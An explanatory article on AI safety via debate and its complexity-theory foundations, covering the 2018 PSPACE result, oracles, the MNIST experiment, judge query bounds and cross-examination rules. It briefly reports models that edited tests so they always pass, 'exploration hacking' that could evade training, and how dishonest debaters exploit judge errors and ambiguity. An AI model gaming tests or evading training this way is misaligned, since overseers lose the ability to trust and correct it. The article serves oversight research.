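# Complexity-theoretic models of AI safety via debate: the protocols, their revisions and the experiments

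## Background: weak judges, powerful provers and complexity classes

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on work that people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a weaker judge (usually a person) picks the winner, and the training process rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and studied it with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Later theoretical work on debate has mostly used the same tools.

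### The missing training signal

Much of modern AI training uses reward. A model produces an output, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a simple task, such as labelling an image, a person can show the model the right answer. Other tasks are too hard for a person to do but easy to judge, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the output by comparing numbers, checking a formal proof or running tests.

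Training an AI system is hard when nobody can tell a good output from one that merely looks good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent must make dozens of small choices, most of them with several defensible options, and follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished work directly. A faulty reward can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Li and colleagues point to coding environments with small configuration errors, where models learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

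Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes in the problem both scarce supervision and supervisors who are less capable than the model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example.

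In debate, a second model searches for flaws in the first model's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step that calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. It is harder to determine whether this kind of narrowing leads to the right verdict against every possible liar, and complexity theory can make that question exact.

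### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are families of questions with yes-or-no answers. They ask how fast the number of steps needed to answer a question grows with its length, *n*. Polynomial growth means something like *n*² or *n*³ steps, and exponential growth means something like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. By convention, "efficient" means polynomial. The convention is rough, since a method that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless, but Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it has matched practice often enough for complexity theorists to be comfortable with it.

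The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One is deciding whether two whole numbers have a common divisor larger than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* works through Euclid's method for this problem, which takes at most about five divisions for each digit of the smaller number. Two 100-digit numbers need at most about 500 divisions, while trying every possible divisor would take longer than the universe has existed.

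NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a checker can verify in polynomial time. Finding such a proof may be much harder. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of that size, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. (In the formal version, the size of the group is part of the question.) NP requires short proofs only for "yes" answers, and if no such group exists, there is no obvious short proof of that.

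PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in *n*, with no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go on an *n*-by-*n* board with a cap on the number of moves. A program can explore every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory each time. It would take an extremely long time, but it would only need to store the current line and some bookkeeping.

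NEXP is larger still. Its "yes" answers also have proofs, but the proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a short program might describe a map of 2ⁿ countries by reporting whether any two of them share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A complete colouring would prove that it can, but for *n* = 300 the colouring would have more entries than the visible universe has atoms.

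P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in NEXP, meaning that every problem in each class also belongs to the next. PSPACE contains NP because a program can try all the candidate proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. NEXP contains PSPACE because a machine with *B* bits of memory can run for only about 2ᴮ steps before it stops or repeats itself, so exponential time is enough to solve any problem in PSPACE.

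A class that contains another may still be equal to it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, but not that NP, or even PSPACE, is strictly larger than P, though nearly all of them believe it. Fortnow wrote in December 2026, just after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that he still did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". This matters for debate because, if P and PSPACE were the same class, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer every PSPACE question alone, and the debaters would add nothing.

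### Proof by questioning

An ordinary proof is a text that the reader checks. In an interactive proof, the reader may also ask questions and toss coins. The prover, who has unlimited computing power, makes a claim. The verifier, who has only polynomial time and no reason to trust the prover, checks it. A protocol specifies who sends which messages and how the verifier decides whether to accept the claim.

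Aaronson explains the idea with the wizard Merlin as prover and King Arthur as verifier. There are two networks, each with about 10,000 points joined by links, and Merlin claims that they are really different, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Listing all the relabellings is out of the question. Instead:

1. Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and sends Merlin the result.
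2. Merlin replies which network Arthur started from.
3. They repeat this as often as Arthur likes.

If the networks differ, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so Merlin can only guess. A lying Merlin has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. This assumes that he cannot see Arthur's choice. Other protocols rest on similar assumptions, for instance that two provers cannot talk to each other.

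The example has the two properties that every such protocol needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with some small probability. Debate has two provers, usually called debaters, and a verifier called the judge. Alice makes a claim and defends it, and Bob disputes it. Completeness then means that an honest Alice with a correct claim wins whatever Bob does, and soundness means that an honest Bob wins against an incorrect claim whatever Alice does. If the protocol involves chance, "wins" means "wins with a probability safely above one half", and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes that probability towards 1. Adding a second prover relieves the verifier of some of the work, because the judge can rely on Bob to find the lie, whereas Arthur had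 to catch Merlin himself.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single untrusted prover. For some years, theorists had reason to think this class was small. According to a timeline in the university course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, two results within two weeks in December 1989 overturned that view. The second, which Shamir (1992) published in full in *IP = PSPACE*, was that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE. This means a verifier with polynomial time and random questions can check the result of a computation that runs for exponentially many steps, as long as the computation fits in polynomial memory.

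On the face of it, this makes a second debater unnecessary.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Shamir's theorem applies only to computations whose code everyone can inspect, because his proof rewrites the steps of the computation as algebra and tests the algebra at random points. A question such as "Is this contract clause fair?" has no code, so the only way to get the answer is to ask someone.

Complexity theorists have a standard device for this called an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. Formally, it is a function 𝒪 from bit strings to {0, 1} that any algorithm in the model may query. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle represents human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. A real person has to answer the judge's queries, while a debater's queries represent its own predictions of what a person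 would answer, based on knowledge from its training. The number of queries the judge makes therefore measures the human labour a debate requires, and the theorists try to keep it small.

A proof or protocol relativises if it still works when every party may query an arbitrary oracle. Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already constructed an oracle in 1987 relative to which some problems whose "no" answers have short proofs have no interactive proof. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that Adam Bouland and four colleagues have found an oracle relative to which even some problems that a quantum computer solves efficiently have no interactive proof, although all such problems have one when there is no oracle. IP = PSPACE therefore cannot provide a guarantee that must hold for every oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues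 give this as the reason to use two provers, since competition between them makes efficient checking possible again, even with an oracle.

The oracle is also an idealisation. In the simplest models it always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer counts as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle whose answers vary randomly and independently between queries. This models a tired or careless judge, whose mistakes average out over repeated queries. It models a prejudice shared by most judges less well, because asking again produces the same mistake.

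### Games and equilibria

To connect a protocol with training, theorists treat the debate as a zero-sum game. At the end, the judge's procedure gives Alice a payoff and Bob the negative of that payoff. Developers can train a model on such a game by self-play, in which it improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go this way. People could not have told it the best move, but the rules of Go make it easy to see who has won.

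Training is meant to settle into an equilibrium that rewards honesty. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A dominant-strategy equilibrium is stronger. Each player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does, so neither needs to predict the other.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy knowing that a follower will see it and pick the best reply. This gives a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a follower who sees the leader's throw can always beat it, but no single throw beats all the others. Similarly, a theorem may show that for each dishonest Alice there is *some* Bob who defeats her, without showing that any one Bob defeats them all. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are also much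 easier to reach in training, because the best strategy stays the same when the opponent changes.

### From a theorem to a trained model

A completeness or soundness theorem describes the best play available under stated assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the problem. Such theorems are useful because a designer can learn before training anything whether a liar can win under best play. If one can, more training will tend to produce better liars. A proof that the honest debater wins under best play is a less secure guide to what training will produce. Irving and colleagues called their own complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

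*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a safety case needs besides a theorem about the protocol. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one requires that training has brought the models close to equilibrium, that the system is rarely wrong at equilibrium, that the error rate does not rise during use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. A theorem about a protocol supports only the second claim, and only if human judges reliably reward correct answers. Reaching equilibrium is also an open problem, because a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say they do not yet know how to rule it out.

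Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use learning theory to study the same gap in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They point out that a learner may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In their model the debaters do not know the judge's standards in advance and must infer them from successive verdicts. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also doubt the usual picture of AI superiority, and think an AI system's advantage over people will probably lie more in facts it has learned about the world than in raw power to solve the hardest instances of NP or PSPACE problems.

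Lechner and colleagues show that wrong verdicts can do more harm in learning by debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a correct label after each guess, *k* corrupted labels add about *k* mistakes, plus a term that matters less as training goes on. In learning by debate, for any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems that a learner can learn with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. If a judge gets one debate in a hundred wrong, the model can be wrong several times as often as the judge, however long the training runs.

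## The 2018 debate game and its equation with PSPACE

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question and any background material. The question might be "Should we interview Eve?", with Eve's résumé attached.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
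5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer. After training, developers can stop the game after step 2 and use the answer without any debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate should end when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt sure, the judge might settle on Bali before hearing about the passport.

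A full case for Alaska would be a huge tree of points and replies. The debate follows a single path through the tree, with each debater picking the branches best for its own side. If both are strong players, the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. This works only if a debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

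The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Some of their early evidence came from a game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that a certain thin rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Players who knew the game found it extremely hard to lie, though nobody ran a formal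 experiment.

### Climbing from P to PSPACE

To analyse the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which questions *q* the game can settle as the number of statements grows.

If the debaters make no statements, the judge computes *H*(*q*), which gives the class P. If Alice makes one statement *x*, the answer is "yes" when some *x* makes the judge output 1, so this case gives NP, with *x* as the short proof.

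A second statement, *y*, lets Bob reply. Suppose the question is whether some circuit with at most 100 gates gives the same outputs as a given larger one. (A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one.) Alice describes a small circuit. The judge can't try every input, so her circuit alone would not settle the question. If she is wrong, Bob names an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and the judge runs both on that input. The answer is "yes" if there is an *x* (written ∃*x*) such that, for every *y* (written ∀*y*), the judge outputs 1.

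| Statements | Condition for "yes" | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP | Learning from reward |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Each fixed number of statements gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Σ₂P is the second level. The theorem is that the game reaches PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. This means that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which best play gives the right answer.

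The 2018 proof takes two lines because it cites a textbook for the fact that alternating "there is" and "for every" captures PSPACE. That fact goes back to *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), whose argument translates easily into a debate. Alice claims that a program using *S* bits of memory gets from its starting snapshot (a full record of its memory at one moment) to one where it outputs "yes", which may take around 2ˢ steps.

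1. Alice states the snapshot halfway through the run.
2. Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half until it is one step long.
4. The judge checks that step against the program's rules.

If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, so Bob can pick a false half each time and end on a false step. If her claim is true, she names the true midpoints and Bob has no false half to pick. Halving the run about *S* times leaves a single step, and each snapshot has about *S* bits, so the whole debate takes about *S*² bits. With 1,000 bits of memory, about a million bits of debate can settle a computation of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

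Debates of this kind can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a program can search all possible debates just as it can search all lines of play in Go. The problems they can decide are therefore exactly those in PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Counting the primes up to an enormous number is hard, but testing whether a single number is prime is easy. In a small version of the game, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. She must back up each count by splitting it between the two halves of its range.

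| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and tested one number, without learning how many primes there are. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her splits have to add up, so at least one half must always have a wrong count. If she had said 18, she could have given the true split every time, and Bob would have ended on a number she classified correctly.

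Debating the number of primes among numbers of up to 300 bits would take about 300 rounds. The judge has little work to do, but the debaters need far more computation. Bob has to know the true count to tell which half is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of up to *n* bits. For 300 bits that is 2¹⁵⁰ steps, too many for any computer to carry out.

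### Why the proof survives a black box

The game works the same way if the 64 numbers are replaced with 64 clauses of a contract and the question is how many of them a lawyer would call unfair. Alice and Bob predict the lawyer's opinions, argue about totals, and end up disagreeing about one clause, which the judge shows to the lawyer. The halving doesn't depend on how anyone tests for primes, so it works equally well when the final test is an oracle, and complexity theorists therefore say that the proof relativises.

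Twenty-five years before the OpenAI paper, Russell and Sundaram (1993) showed in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* that, for every oracle, debates before a judge who reads the whole exchange decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with that oracle. Their proof consists of the words "By simulation." The 2018 theorem was therefore already known, even in the form that allows for human judgement. Irving and colleagues, who do not cite this literature, added the idea of using such a game to train AI systems.

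Fortnow warns in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that the match between alternation and PSPACE fails if a program may send the oracle exponentially long queries without their length counting towards its memory use. For debate, this means that any question for the human judge must be short enough for the debaters to write out.

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, has no such robustness. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that it fails for almost every oracle. In other words, if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, the theorem fails with probability 1. Their counterexample is close to the contract question. Take 2ⁿ possible queries and ask whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A program in PSPACE can go through them one by one and keep count. A verifier with a single prover can't settle it:

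1. The verifier has time for only polynomially many queries, so there is some query that it hardly ever makes.
2. Reverse the oracle's answer to that query. The correct verdict changes from odd to even, or the other way round.
3. The prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier will notice a difference only in the rare runs where it makes that query.
4. The verifier therefore gives nearly the same verdict in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong.

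In a debate, Alice states the count and Bob leads the judge to the query that she has misreported. Chang and colleagues also describe a version of the halving game in which coin flips replace Bob and decide which half to check. An honest Alice still always passes, but a lying Alice nearly always passes too, because Bob knows where the false entry is and random choices rarely lead to it. In the prime example, a random path would reach the number 51 with probability 1/64, and with 2ⁿ numbers it would reach a single false entry with probability 1/2ⁿ.

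In Shamir's proof, algebra replaces Bob, because a lie about one of the proof's polynomials shows up at most of the points where the verifier might test it. Fortnow argues that the theorem doesn't relativise because of this algebra. As evidence, he shows that IP = PSPACE does hold for oracles with suitable algebraic structure, which can also evaluate a polynomial that extends their yes-or-no answers. A lawyer's opinions lack this structure, because she can assess clause 51 but the algebraic test would also need her verdict at points that don't correspond to any clause.

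Complexity theorists had studied competing provers well before 2018, including Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian in a 1997 paper. Their verifier, unlike the judge in the 2018 game, may keep some information from the provers. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's results give PSPACE when each prover speaks once, at the same time as the other. With polynomially many turns, the game reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP. This extra power depends on secrecy, since the class is PSPACE again if the verifier's coin tosses are public, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on these games. But Feige and Kilian relied on the same kind of algebra as Shamir, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023, so their constructions do not carry over to black-box human judgement.

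### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. The prime example shows how much computation the first assumption hides, and later researchers found arguments containing an error that neither debater could feasibly locate.

The assumption about the judge is just as demanding. Suppose a judge is right about every number from 1 to 64 except 51, which he takes for a prime. Alice can claim 19 primes and win, because all her splits are consistent with that one mistake. Being right about 63 of 64 numbers does not protect the judge against an opponent who looks for the exception. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so a liar has many more places to look for a mistake in a long debate.

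Irving and colleagues discuss whether people could be good enough at the last step, using the example of a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. After some narrowing, the dispute is about whether three statements imply a fourth:

- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
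- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.
- Therefore, the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows if both debaters accept the premises. The critic can't then attack a premise, having already said where the *first* mistake was. Irving and colleagues nonetheless expected this example to leave readers uneasy. A liar might include a step that only looks logical, and people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Many real judgements also weigh several kinds of evidence at once. Halving works well when the parts combine by addition, as in the primes example, but it may give the wrong result when they combine in a less orderly way.

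The halving argument also needs a deterministic computation, in which each step has only one possible outcome. Suppose Alice has to report a typical result of 100 coin tosses, and she reports 100 heads. Bob can narrow the dispute to any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for one toss, so he has nothing to refute. In principle, the question can specify all the random numbers in advance, which makes the computation deterministic again. Irving and colleagues doubted that practical systems could learn to play that version, especially for chaotic processes such as the weather, and left the problem open. Protocols for debate with random steps appeared in 2023.

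### A judge that sees six pixels

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used a judge that was often wrong. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images. The network received only a few non-black pixels from each image, chosen at random, and was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The researchers then froze the network and used it as the judge.

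Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, which they could not lie about but could select to mislead the judge. The judge then compared its scores for the two claimed digits and ignored the other eight. The debaters were untrained search programs. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trial continuations with full access to the judge, so play was close to the best possible. To make things hard for the honest side, the researchers ran a game for each of the nine false digits on every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded.

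"AI safety via debate" also reports a version of the experiment in which the liar did not have to name a digit beforehand. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie not declared | Honest debater wins, lie declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

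The version without a declared digit is the closer comparison with the judge alone, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. In that version, debate adds 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Making the liar commit to a digit adds another 25.5 and 14.5 points. Without a commitment, the liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels suggest and then push the judge towards it. The honest debater won only 51.0% of such games when moving first with four pixels. Irving and colleagues connect this with the theory, in which a short debate can represent a huge tree of arguments only because each side has to declare its line of argument in advance and keep to it. Alice likewise loses when she lies in the prime example because she has to stand by her earlier counts.

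The experiment therefore bears on the theorem's weakest assumption, because it shows that honesty can have a large advantage under near-best play even when the judge is unreliable. But it provides little evidence about whether debate can extend what a judge can decide from P to PSPACE. The game lasts at most six moves, every revealed pixel is genuine, and there is no chain of successively smaller claims for an opponent to follow. The judge was also trained on correctly labelled images, and such labels would not exist for the questions debate is meant to answer.

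Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s. It was easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing black where one of its strokes should be, but the rules didn't allow it.

### How little the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length may still be far too long for a judge to read in full. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of it the judge can skip. In their model, both debaters see the *n*-bit input to a yes-or-no question and write a transcript of any length. The judge reads single bits of the input or the transcript, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The debate query complexity of the question is the fewest bits a judge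 can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided that the honest side plays well.

This number is very small because the debaters can also do the judge's computation. Suppose an ordinary judge would compute the verdict with a circuit of *m* gates.

1. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate in that circuit.
2. Bob points to one gate where he says her output is wrong. If all her outputs are correct but the verdict is in his favour, he points to the final gate.
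3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs.

The total is log₂ *m* + 3. For a judge whose reasoning would fill a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The main theorem is that the questions with a debate query complexity of order log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the program a hint of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length. So a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can decide anything that a judge who reads the entire debate can. To prove the converse, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the fact that a judge who reads ℓ bits, one after another, has fewer than 2^ℓ places where it might look, which is polynomially many if ℓ is of order log *n*. The debaters can leave out the rounds that the judge would never look at, and a table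 of the judge's possible moves can serve as the hint.

By the same count, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* queries if the answer can depend on every bit of the input, because it must be able to look at any of the *n* bits. A judge that tosses coins and may err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries.

Debate over a million-bit input needs at least about 20 queries, which is log₂ of a million, and the upper bound depends on how much computing the original judge would have done. If that judge needed a circuit of *n*³ gates, the bound would be about 63, which is still very little to read. Because the bound grows with the complexity of the judge's task, Brown-Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem.

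Debate is linked to one of the hardest areas of complexity theory, proving that particular problems need large circuits. If a circuit of *m* gates answers the question itself, Alice can write out that circuit, and the judge again needs at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. Suppose someone proved that a certain problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits, six more than the obvious minimum. Then log₂ *m* would have to be at least log₂ *n* + 3, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8*n* gates. That would beat the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem, which is about 5*n* and dates from 2002. Anyone hoping to prove debate inefficient for some ordinary problem therefore faces the same obstacles as circuit theorists.

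Judges who skip most of a debate were studied long before debate was proposed as a safety method. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who tosses about log *n* coins to decide where to look, and then reads a *constant* number of bits of the debate, can still decide every problem in PSPACE. This is consistent with the lower limit of log₂ *n*, because their judge already knows the question and only the bits of the debate count. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later shortened such debates to roughly the size of the circuit that defines the original one. Research continues, for example in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026). Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose paper does not cite Condon's, reach their own result without algebra or coin tosses.

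They leave open how many bits the judge must read when the debate also depends on human values, which they would model as an oracle. Russell and Sundaram had already found a limit of this kind in 1993. They let the judge toss coins, query a random oracle and read up to about *n*ᵏ bits of the debate, for any fixed *k*. With probability 1, such a judge can't solve some problems in NP relative to that oracle. Their example is the problem of deciding whether any string of *n*²ᵏ bits passes a test that the oracle defines. Alice can write down a string that passes, but the judge isn't allowed to read all of it and so can't submit it to the oracle. Similarly, 23 bits are enough to check one logical step in an argument about a clause of the contract, but whoever decides whether the clause is fair has to read the clause.

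## Cross-examination: a rule from human debates that raised the formal limit to NEXP

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI tried out debate with people in all the roles. They wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts, even if one of the experts was lying. They reasoned that if they couldn't find such rules for human physicists, debate would probably also fail with AI systems that know more than any physicist.

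*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need little mathematics but mislead careful people. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice melts into as much water as it was pushing aside. The team avoided questions whose answers its debaters knew but couldn't explain, such as one about slinkies that they knew only from videos.

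At first the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters, and the judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. So the researchers set a target of judges picking the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, instead of looking for small improvements over a baseline. In theory honesty has a built-in advantage, and they wanted rules that made this advantage obvious. They do not report reaching the target.

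### Evasion and structured rounds

In the 2018 theorem, Bob wins by steering the dispute towards the false part of Alice's case. Honest debaters had no reliable way to do this in free text. A liar could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The liar asked what that meant, then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A liar could also break the problem down misleadingly, then make only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking the framework tended to do worse than those who built their own case.

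The team responded with structured rounds, in which the two sides write simultaneously so that neither gains by going first:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in all.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
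4. The debate moves to one challenged objection. In the next round, one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That verdict settles the whole debate.

The rules did not specify who picks the objection in step 4, so the team let the liar pick as a precaution. Judges assumed that one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both sides agreed on and look for evidence of a lie instead of comparing two whole cases.

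### What "the iceberg" means

Short claims made it easier to exploit ambiguity. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Alice, who is lying, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. The air weighs almost nothing, so losing it hardly changes the total displacement, and the water doesn't spill. But Alice's key phrase has two meanings:

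| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice below the waterline | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air below the waterline | False | Follows |

If Bob disputes the increase, Alice says she meant the ice alone, but if he disputes the spill, she says she meant the ice and the air. Bob has few characters in which to explain the switch, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. They compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The judge can't simply punish vagueness, because an honest debater with 250 characters will also be vague.

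Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will dispute. Bob asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

- If the copy answers "only the ice", he disputes the spill.
- If it answers "the ice and the air", he disputes the increase.
- If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.
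- If the copy refuses to answer, he rephrases the question, and then shows the judge the refusal.

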